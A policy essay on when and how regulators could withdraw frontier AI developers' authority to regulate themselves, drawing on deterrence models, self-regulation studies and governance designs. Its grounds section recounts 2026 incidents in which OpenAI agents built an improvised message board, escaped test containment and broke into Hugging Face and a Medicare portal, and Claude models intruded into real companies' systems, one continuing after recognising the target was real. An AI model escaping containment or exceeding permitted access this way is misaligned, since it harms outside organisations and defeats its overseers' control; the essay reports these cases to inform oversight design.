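Outsiders can get these agreements only when the company needs something from them. Bonta and Jennings could bargain because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to restructure, and the FTC could bargain because Facebook wanted to settle a case. A public body has no such leverage over Google, Meta or xAI until one of them breaks a law or wants permission for something. To put the same conditions on every developer, a legislature would have to write them into law and give someone outside the company the right to see the committee's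 decisions and enforce them.

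## When is the threat of withdrawal credible?

The threat of losing its authority deters a developer only if it expects the regulator to follow through. It won't expect that if the regulator has nobody to take over the developer's regulatory work, or if withdrawal would hurt many people who did nothing wrong. A regulator can often deter more with a modest sanction it would almost certainly use than with a severe one it probably wouldn't. Evidence from other industries suggests that self-regulation does poorly without outside pressure, but there is less evidence on how strong that pressure must be. For frontier AI, the European Commission comes closest to having a credible threat.

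### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, picture a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it for good. The width of each layer represents how often the regulator uses it, with most cases resolved by persuasion and very few ending in revocation.

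The severe penalties at the top of the pyramid are meant to make firms cooperate with the milder measures at the base. A firm that expects no escalation can save money by haggling over every request, even when complying would cost little. If each refusal brings a heavier penalty, the firm has less to gain from stalling. The regulator should also forgive a firm that starts to comply, because a firm that expects punishment either way has little reason to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite think this approach suits both managers who care only about profit and managers who want to do the right thing and would feel insulted by early punishment.

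A regulator whose only sanction is revocation is in a weak position. A broadcasting regulator, for example, can't close a television station over a minor breach without a public outcry, and the station's owners know that. The Cato Institute similarly argues that delisting, a stock exchange's main threat against a listed company, is too harsh for some violations and too mild for others.

Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the bottom. Next is "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules, and a public body approves them and enforces them if the firms don't. Above that, the government writes the rules and decides when to punish violations, and at the top it punishes every violation automatically. California's SB 53 falls between the two lowest levels, because the state can enforce a developer's safety framework but doesn't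 approve it. The European Commission would move the AI industry up the pyramid if it replaced the code of practice with its own rules.

The pyramid is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. Braithwaite and a colleague studied 96 Australian regulators and found a group of "benign big guns", including the central bank, that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data can't show whether these agencies achieved more than others. An agency that never revokes a licence may be so feared that it doesn't need to, or it may be too friendly with the industry.

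The pyramid also requires patience. On his website, Braithwaite describes a presumption that regulators will try the gentler strategies until they fail. That makes sense for a nursing home with poor records. But if a developer was about to repeat a test from which an AI agent had escaped, a regulator could not reasonably send a warning letter and wait. It would have to start higher up the pyramid.

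### A simple model of deterrence

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a developer gains *g* by being lax, perhaps by releasing a model before it has finished the safety tests. The regulator detects this with probability *d*. If it does, it withdraws the developer's authority with probability *q*, which costs the developer *L*. A developer that cares only about money complies when

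$$d \times q \times L > g$$

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by breaking the rules, has a 0.5 chance of being caught, and would lose $400 million if its authority to regulate itself were withdrawn. It complies only if *q*, the probability it assigns to the regulator withdrawing that authority after catching it, exceeds 50 ÷ (0.5 × 400), or 25%.

By the time the regulator has to decide, the developer has already been lax, and withdrawal can't undo that. The regulator would have to find staff to judge the developer's models, defend its decision in court and answer complaints from the developer's customers. Without that staff, it would have to block every release or let models through unchecked. If hospitals depended on the developer's services, stopping them could do more harm than the original violation. The developer can foresee all this, so *q* might fall to 0.05 or lower.

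The table shows how several sanctions compare when the chance of detection is 0.5.

| Sanction | Cost to the developer | Chance that the regulator uses it | Expected loss | Does it deter a $50 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation, with staff ready to take over | $400 million | 0.30 | $60 million | Yes |
| Revocation, with no staff | $400 million | 0.05 | $10 million | No |
| A revocation twice as costly, with no staff | $800 million | 0.025 | $10 million | No |
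| Loss of the right to judge cyber tests for six months | $120 million | 0.90 | $54 million | Yes |

Doubling the harm that revocation does to a developer doesn't strengthen the threat if it makes the regulator half as likely to revoke. Taking away only the developer's right to judge its cyber tests would harm it less than a third as much as revocation, but a regulator with a few cyber specialists could do it. The FAA took over Boeing's final inspections, and the SEC censured the NASD in 1996. Both were also partial sanctions, imposed when full revocation would have been hard to carry out.

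A partial sanction can also make revocation more credible. A regulator that has already warned a developer, fined it and taken over its cyber tests will find it easier to convince a judge that only revocation is left.

But a sanction can be too small to deter a violation. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, even if it were certain, couldn't deter a violation worth more than that to the developer. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. With the same chance of detection, about a 17% chance that the Commission would impose the full fine would be enough to deter a violation worth €50 million.

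Detection matters just as much. If the regulator had only a 10% chance of noticing the laxity, the developer's expected loss would be $40 million even if revocation were certain to follow, and it would still gain by being lax. A regulator that can't observe what happens inside the company may therefore be unable to deter it, however willing it is to revoke.

Real companies don't make this calculation so neatly. Braithwaite's interviews with executives convinced him that many value their company's reputation for its own sake and obey some laws that nobody enforces. Developers also have to guess at *q*, and a regulator can exploit this. British water pollution inspectors used to hint that prosecution would have terrible consequences, although the fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States.

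### How a government threat can make an industry body stricter

An industry body can also respond to a threat by policing its members more closely. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organization that investigates fraud but cares only about its members' welfare.

In a typical case, an agent invests a customer's money, and only the agent can see how well the investment has done. The agent could report a poor result and keep the difference. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) explains that the customer can rely on the self-regulatory organization (SRO) to catch dishonest agents, or can pay the agent a large bonus for reporting a good result. The less often the SRO investigates, the larger the bonus has to be, so its members profit from lax enforcement. The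 SRO still investigates sometimes, because some customers would take their money elsewhere if it stopped.

DeMarzo and colleagues then add a government that can carry out its own investigations. Their result depends on four assumptions about it:

- it wants what is best for customers
- left to itself, it would investigate more often than the SRO would
- its investigations cost more, because it has less information
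- it acts after seeing what the SRO has done

Customers pay for all investigations, so expensive government investigations drive some customers away, and the members of the self-regulatory organization (SRO) lose business. The SRO therefore investigates just enough to keep the government out.

Van Koten and Ortmann put numbers on the model so that they could test it. Their main version gives the SRO three choices.

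| How often the SRO investigates | Government's best response | SRO's payoff | SRO's payoff if the government never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Investigate 67% of the time | 8 | 10 |
| 32% of the time | Investigate another 32% of the time | 10 | 17 |
| 67% of the time | Do nothing | 11 | 11 |

If the SRO expects the government to respond, it does best by investigating 67% of the time. If it is sure that the government will stay out, it investigates only 32% of the time. Its payoff then rises from 11 to 17, and the customers' payoff falls from 13 to 7. The government's readiness to investigate therefore roughly doubles the SRO's enforcement, even though the government never has to investigate.

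In the experiment, 168 people in Prague played either the self-regulatory organization (SRO) or the government over ten rounds. At first, fewer than half of the pairs made the predicted choices. By the last few rounds, 50% to 60% did. Random choices would have matched the prediction 11% of the time. The people playing the government almost always chose their best response by the end. The people playing the SRO, who had to predict that response, made most of the mistakes.

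Van Koten and Ortmann conclude that the model's predictions held up. That seems a little generous, since at least 40% of the pairs did not reach the predicted result. The experiment also couldn't test whether a real government would act, because the players could see from their payoffs that acting was worthwhile.

AI developers differ from the agents in this model because an investor can leave a dishonest broker, whereas someone harmed by an escaped AI agent may never have been the developer's customer. An AI industry body would therefore lose less business by being lax and depend even more on outside pressure to be strict.

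*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that investigations by an industry body can also displace the damage to reputation that would otherwise keep agents honest, and leave customers worse off. For example, a hospital might stop asking hard questions about a model once an industry body has approved it.

### Self-regulation without sanctions

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself with almost no sanctions. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

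Under Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme, each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI developers do under their safety frameworks. A board member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which ran the programme, described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme's codes, but it had not done so when Andrew King and Michael Lenox published their study of the programme in 2000.

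In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, using emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme, perhaps because they had the most to gain from its good name. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors.

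The difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Their study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to help than that it did harm. The study also covers only emissions, and members may have made more progress on other parts of the codes, such as preparing for accidents.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period. Lenox attributed the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

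King and Lenox did not test whether sanctions would have worked better, because the companies faced almost none. According to Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later argued that effective programmes need impartial checks and rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

### Self-regulation under surveillance

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the EPA to police their own compliance. Plants were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

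A direct threat can lead a company to promise whatever will satisfy the regulator and then do little about it. This complicates the simple model, which predicts that close surveillance will help because it raises the chance of detection. A developer that hires outside assessors to avoid a lawsuit might similarly give them less help than one that wants to know what they'll find.

Short and Toffel also found that plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement backed by penalties. A regulator should therefore be wary when a developer that has repeatedly broken its own rules promises to regulate itself better.

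The most encouraging example comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and set standards. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox summarise, credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. He called the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then carried out its own inspections and ordered one shutdown.

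INPO could report a plant to a regulator that would close it, so it didn't have to close the plant itself. But nuclear operators had other reasons to cooperate. The operators were few, and government regulation limited competition, so a careful operator was less likely to lose customers to a careless one. The regulator also enforced its own safety rules, which makes INPO's contribution to safety hard to separate from the government's.

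### The conditions in frontier AI

As in nuclear power, only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a disaster at one would probably damage them all. But AI developers compete fiercely. If a developer could win billions of dollars in business by releasing a model a few months early, the threatened loss would have to be much larger than in the example above.

Some failures are also easier to detect than others. The Hugging Face break-in had a victim outside OpenAI who could report it, whereas a developer's mistake about a danger threshold may never be discovered. The assessors working inside OpenAI make discovery more likely, but only for four months and at one company.

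No American agency appears ready to take over all of a developer's safety decisions, so the threat of full revocation is not very credible. A threat of partial revocation is more plausible, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models and Congress could give it the final say on cyber risk alone.

A regulator can take away a developer's right to approve its next model while hospitals keep using the current one, so dependence on existing services is less of an obstacle than it might seem. OpenAI's 11-day pause in training and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also suggest that a large developer can survive a short interruption, although it would surely resist one it hadn't chosen.

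The political conditions for a credible threat are worse. The deterrent effect that DeMarzo and colleagues describe depends on the government wanting more enforcement than the industry does, but the White House told the companies to agree on standards themselves before it did anything more. The planned Standards Authority would therefore have little reason to be stricter than its members want.

The European Commission is closer to the government in the model, because it can watch how the industry's code works and then replace it. It can also sanction individual developers, but it is not known to have done so, and developers therefore have little basis for judging whether it would. One modest fine, imposed quickly, would probably deter them more than a higher maximum fine.

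## Who should hold the power to withdraw?

A public regulator should decide whether to withdraw a developer's authority to regulate itself, because it can have the legal power to compel a company and be accountable to voters for using it. But a regulator acting alone would know too little about the models and would be too easy for politicians to control. It needs outside experts to find the facts, a court to check its decisions, and the developer's own board to stop dangerous work while it decides.

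### Four candidates

A national regulator, a multistakeholder panel, the developer's board or a court could each hold sole power to withdraw a developer's authority to regulate itself. The panel would have members from several groups with an interest in the outcome, such as developers, scientists, governments and civil society. The court in this comparison acts only when a regulator applies to it. The table gives rough judgements about the United States in late 2026.

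| | National regulator | Multistakeholder panel | Developer's board | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Low at present | High, if it pays well and can see the evidence | Full access, but few experts | Low, relies on each side's experts |
| Independence from the developer | Fairly high | Depends on who appoints and pays | Low | High |
| Independence from politicians | Low | Could be fairly high | High | High, but politicians may control the regulator that applies |
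| Speed | Days to months | Weeks | Hours | Days for a temporary order, often years for a final one |
| Legal power to compel | Strong, if a statute grants it | None without a statute or contract | Complete within the company | Strong |
| Accountability | To elected politicians and the courts | Weak | Mostly to shareholders | Published reasons and appeals |

The board is much the fastest, but its decisions are still self-regulation.

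A court is hard for either side to capture, but it usually acts late. In nineteenth-century California, gold miners blasted away hillsides with high-pressure water until a court order effectively outlawed the method in 1884. By then the damage to the Sacramento Valley was inescapable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argues in *Slippery slop* that enforcers should use existing laws on negligence, defective products and consumer protection against AI companies now. They would not have to wait for Congress. But Khan also wants mandatory testing and independent supervision, which judges are badly placed to provide.

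### Amodei's case for an agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI regulation modelled on the FAA. He had previously supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and incidents. He writes that nobody knew at the time what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed the important ones. He thinks the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model have since made the danger clear.

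Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model only if it presented an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas. The law would also need protections against political favouritism.

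This would take the final decision on release away from every large developer, including those that had done nothing wrong. The agency could then delegate parts of that decision to developers it trusted, as the FAA does with Boeing, and take them back later without needing a new legal basis.

The Los Angeles Times column objects that AI companies welcome regulation only if they designed it. The best reply is that Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he also opposes weakening developers' liability for harm and wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Still, Amodei chose the plan's four risk areas, and they leave out the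 harm to children that several attorneys general are suing OpenAI over.

A more serious objection is that an AI agency would be exposed to political pressure. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House because of the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A president could dismiss the head of an AI agency for blocking a friend's model, or for refusing to block a critic's.

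Published criteria and outside test results would make a politically motivated order harder to defend in court. Courts offer much less protection against an agency's inaction, because American judges rarely make an agency enforce the law against a particular company. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi noticed this problem on a first look at the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. The bill would create an emergency power to shut down models but leave enforcement to one Commerce Department official. If that official wasn't interested in enforcing it, the states couldn't step in, because the bill would permanently override their laws.

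An agency would also struggle to hire people who understand the models. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) contrasts a researcher's $1.5 million pay with a $150,000 government job. It argues that prestige and a sense of mission used to make up some of the difference, until the government made its officials easier to dismiss. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, recounts that senior officials fired a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of his appointment. Amodei's plan partly avoids this hiring problem because private organisations could run the tests under government inspection, but the agency would still need a few people who can recognise a bad test.

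The Trump administration mainly objects that regulation would slow innovation. Trump cancelled an executive order on AI for that reason an hour before he was due to sign it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. Sriram Krishnan, his senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI". Taha reports in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that Trump dismissed calls for tighter control in September as "hoaxes" and a "conspiracy".

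The warnings are not hoaxes, but the concern that regulation could slow innovation is serious. The public blames a regulator for approving a dangerous product but seldom for delaying a useful one, so regulators tend to be too cautious. Amodei also concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Both problems are stronger arguments against requiring approval for every model in advance than against a power to act when a particular developer has failed.

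The best reply to the administration is that it already blocks models, but without rules. In June the commerce secretary put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, because Amazon researchers had got around one of Fable's safeguards. According to TechCentral, Anthropic had to disable both models overnight and restored them two weeks later, after a negotiation that the company said followed no protocol. Hyperdimensional calls the result a licensing system in which nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Developers could probably plan more easily under even a strict written rule.

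Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so an AI bill has a better chance of passing. But Trump could veto it, and some Democrats want much more than an agency. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

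### Independent standards and the charge of a cartel

Gadinis would build on what developers already do. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and it once led the company to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party checks that such reviews happen. Gadinis therefore wants frontier developers to be held to a written standard and auditors to verify that they meet it.

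Standards and audits are probably the best way to discover that a developer has failed, but they don't themselves withdraw its authority to regulate itself. In accounting, a securities regulator can act against a company whose accounts break the standard. An AI standard would also need a public body to enforce it, though that body would have less room for favouritism than one that set its requirements case by case.

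Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar point about the industry's own plans: "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard" (quoted in TechCentral). In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he argues that the White House accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* focuses on making developers' decisions serve the public interest. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports accepting the companies' offer to help write standards, as long as governments and civil society take part and someone can enforce the result.

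The best reply to Wheeler comes from an adviser to the nuclear industry's inspection institute, who argues in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that self-regulation worked because the industry supplied the best experts. Inspectors who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. That is a good reason to use the industry's experts, but nuclear operators also had a federal regulator that could shut their plants. The adviser also worries that the American government has lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI, which tends to support Wheeler.

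Aidan Gomez of Cohere bases his charge of a cartel partly on the credit-rating agencies, which the Council on Foreign Relations also cites as a warning. He writes in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that the SEC designated three agencies in 1975 and never published criteria for how others might qualify, and that there were still only three 25 years later.

This is a strong argument against letting Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decide who may test models or join their body, but a weaker one against common standards, which a public body could write with open criteria for entry. Gomez seems to agree, since he told a Canadian summit that solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also praised Trump for opposing self-regulation. Two weeks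 later, as Khan points out, Trump sat among AI executives and promised "tremendous self-regulation".

Government involvement would also reduce the companies' legal risk. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement between competitors to slow development could break antitrust law. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so the firm considers it important to involve the government and perhaps to create a new exemption.

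### Who sits on the panel, and who pays them?

No multistakeholder panel has had the power to withdraw an AI developer's authority. Accounting is the most useful comparison. Gadinis describes how the profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as "a club" for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 it was replaced by a board whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards, which makes them binding.

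Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments of the foundation's trustees, who choose the board's members. Gadinis describes this as a veto over the members themselves. Either way, governments can reject a bad candidate but can't tell anyone how to vote. An AI panel could copy this, with scientific bodies, civil society groups and developers each nominating candidates. The earlier Lawfare article on a supervised industry regulator calls the membership of the regulator's board perhaps "the most consequential design choice", since a board captured by the industry would write rules that favor it.

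Developers would probably have to fund the body that holds this power, but they shouldn't be able to withhold the money. The United States has solved this problem in accounting with a compulsory levy on public companies, which funds its accounting standards board. Companies have to pay even if they dislike the board's decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations would allow no industry money into standard-setting, which would better protect independence but depend on securing other funding every year.

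Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in AI, because few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked for a developer, own its shares or know someone who does. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, asks in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* how anyone would select supposedly independent evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Neither claim shows that an evaluator has changed a finding, but a panel should still require its members to disclose ties to developers and to sit out cases involving those developers. Employees of a rival should sit out too, because the rival could profit from a suspension.

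Those absences make the quorum important. The international accounting board needs at least 60% of its members present to make ordinary decisions, and nine votes out of 14 to approve a new standard. Suppose an AI panel had nine members, three of them from developers. If the quorum was seven, those three could block any decision by staying away. If it was five, they could clear a company by outvoting the other two members at a meeting where only five attended. A quorum of five that included at least four people from outside the industry would prevent both.

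Good rules on pay and membership don't remove political pressure. In October 2008, as banks were failing, European politicians demanded looser accounting rules. Within days, the International Accounting Standards Board skipped its usual public consultation and changed its standard in a way that let banks avoid reporting some losses.

### Should the panel decide or advise?

A purely advisory panel is easy to create, but officials can easily ignore it. The US National AI Advisory Committee advises the president and other officials on subjects from competitiveness to legal rights, but it doesn't write regulations or bring enforcement actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Oversight Enters a Crucial Summer of Deadlines*. The committee that voted against the college accreditor ACICS had a narrower job and more influence. A later education secretary could still restore the accreditor, but she had to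 explain why she disagreed with the findings against it.

The United States also uses a panel, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron, to replace much of the audit profession's self-regulation. Its five members can fine an audit firm or revoke the registration it needs to audit public companies. Only two of them may be certified accountants, and a levy funds their work. But the SEC appoints them, reviews their sanctions and can remove them. The SEC replaced the board's chair after a new president took office in 2021 and again in 2025.

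American law makes it difficult to give an independent panel final authority. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes Mark Thomas's requirement that an industry body's rules "bind members with the force of law". If private members had final authority over such rules, courts could strike down the arrangement under the private nondelegation doctrine. If the government appointed the members and gave them its own powers, *Slaughter* suggests the president could dismiss them.

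A panel that only finds facts avoids most of this problem. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* proposes that private bodies measure and assess, while the government keeps the coercive decisions. It argues that how safe is safe enough is a political question for accountable institutions. A Lawfare article on *Slaughter* also favours giving some control to non-state bodies, with a federal agency as the final check. The panel could also keep the technical standards current. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) would give that job to a permanent board because fixed standards can't keep up with AI.

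### A divided design

Several bodies could therefore share the power to withdraw. The Cato Institute describes a similar system in which evaluators test models, an industry body investigates and may recommend that a model lose its certification, and a federal agency oversees the process. The version below replaces the industry body with a panel and adds the developer's board. The delays are estimates.

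| Task | Who does it | What this prevents | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a failure | Anyone, including employees and rivals | A developer hiding its mistakes | Almost none, apart from sifting out false reports |
| Stop the dangerous work | The developer's board | Further harm while others deliberate | None |
| Find the facts | The panel | Officials ignoring or inventing technical evidence | Several weeks |
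| Decide on withdrawal | The regulator | Private companies using public power against rivals | Days or weeks |
| Review the decision | A court | Arbitrary or political orders | None if the order stays in force, possibly a year or more if it doesn't |

When several parties divide the work of withdrawing authority, none of them has to be good at everything. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and an outside assessor reports it. The board must stop that kind of test the same day, even if managers think the report is mistaken. The panel then examines the logs and finds that staff had ignored two earlier alerts. The regulator takes away the developer's right to approve its own test environments, and a judge later checks whether the evidence supports that order.

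Dividing the work also makes a withdrawal easier to block. Suppose the panel, the regulator and the court each reach the right answer 90% of the time, independently of one another, and the developer always appeals. A withdrawal needs all three to agree, so a justified one would succeed 73% of the time and an unjustified one 0.1% of the time. With a single decision-maker, those figures would be 90% and 10%. The real figures would be less extreme, because the regulator and the court would both rely on the panel's findings and so would not be independent. But the division still protects developers better than it protects the public, so the board has to act before there is proof, and the regulator needs an emergency power in case the board does not.

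A regulator could also refuse to act on the panel's findings. The panel should therefore be able to publish them, with secrets removed, and the regulator should have to respond publicly. If the response was unconvincing, state attorneys general could apply to a court, unless Congress had taken that power from them.

The nuclear adviser warns that engineers may tell a panel less if its findings could lead to their employer losing its authority. He credits the nuclear industry's institute with keeping learning about risks separate from punishing companies. The panel could handle minor incidents confidentially and pass only serious or repeated failures to the regulator, although developers would then argue about what counts as serious.

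### A developer active in several countries

Developers usually offer the same model in many countries, and the developer's home government has the most control over it. When the US government restricted Fable 5, customers everywhere lost access. TechCentral points out that South Africa would also have no say in the American body that Hassabis proposed, even though that body could decide which models reach the South African market. Regulators elsewhere, such as the European Commission, can keep a model off their own markets, but they have little control over a training run in California.

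The home regulator should therefore decide whether a developer may judge its own training and testing, and every other country should decide for its own market. Countries could share the panel's findings to avoid repeating the same tests, without having to accept each other's decisions. That freedom mattered in aviation after the second 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that, but the FAA, which had approved the design, did not act until 13 March.

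Governments can make different decisions without conflict. If Australia required an outside assessor to judge a model's cyber tests and the United States didn't, the developer could use the assessor for the version it sold in Australia. A conflict would arise if Australia demanded test results that the United States had classified. Governments would need to agree in advance on who could see such results.

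A developer might also move its riskiest tests to a country with no regulator, so its home regulator's order should at least cover its foreign subsidiaries. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warns that without enforceable common standards, some companies will cut corners for profit in a "race to the bottom". Amodei wants democracies to adopt compatible standards and make their coalition attractive enough for others to join. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also want international rules, but with civil society represented. Wheeler lists the Basel Committee's standards, which national regulators enforce, among the international standards that have worked.

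Revoking a developer's authority to regulate itself would not help much with a model whose weights are already public. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI released its latest model that way, and no authority can recall it. A Chinese regulator could still stop Zhipu from judging its next model, but regulators elsewhere probably could not.

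## What grounds should justify withdrawal?

A regulator should be able to suspend a risky activity after a serious incident without first proving that the developer was careless. It should have to prove fault to punish a developer for longer. It should reserve revocation mostly for developers that lie to it or deny it access, because it can't supervise a company whose reports it can't trust.

### Three incidents of 2026

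OpenAI's staff had at least three warnings before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May they saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, and on 27 June they let a cyber evaluation continue after an alarm. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, responders found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the evaluations two days later.

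Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public a day later.

OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Some staff had seen the message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI also trained some of the agents during the weeks the board was in use, which may have taught them to build another.

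On 19 June, Australian time, a different OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

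The choice of inbox may have been routine, since OpenAI's policy is generally to report software flaws through the recipient's own procedure, with a preference for security email addresses. That is sensible for reporting a flaw, but OpenAI also had to tell a government that an OpenAI agent had broken in. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and said that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

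On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 evaluation runs for similar cases, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It began notifying the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had still not reached one of the three, and the other two had not noticed the break-ins.

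Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data and continued its attack after recognising that the company was probably real. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate all four. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

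### Six kinds of ground

| Ground | What the regulator needs to show | Likely abuse | Sanction that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements to the regulator | The statement, a record that contradicts it, and signs that someone responsible knew | Treating an honest mistake as a lie | Revocation, if the lie was deliberate |
| Repeated failure to follow its own rules | The rule in force at the time, the breaches and the earlier warnings | Adding up trivial breaches | Narrowing, then revocation if the breaches continue |
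| Lost independence of internal checks | Who appoints, pays and dismisses the reviewers, and what happened to those who objected | Officials using it to choose the company's staff | Suspension until the company restores independence |
| Methods overtaken by the technology | Dangers that the developer's tests missed and other tests found | Rivals promoting their own tests | Narrowing |
| Serious harm or a near miss | What happened, and what stopped it from getting worse | Reacting to headlines | Short suspension of the activity involved |
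| Refusal of access or late reporting | Dated requests and replies, and when staff first knew | Demands that no company could meet in time | Suspension until the company complies, then revocation if it still refuses |

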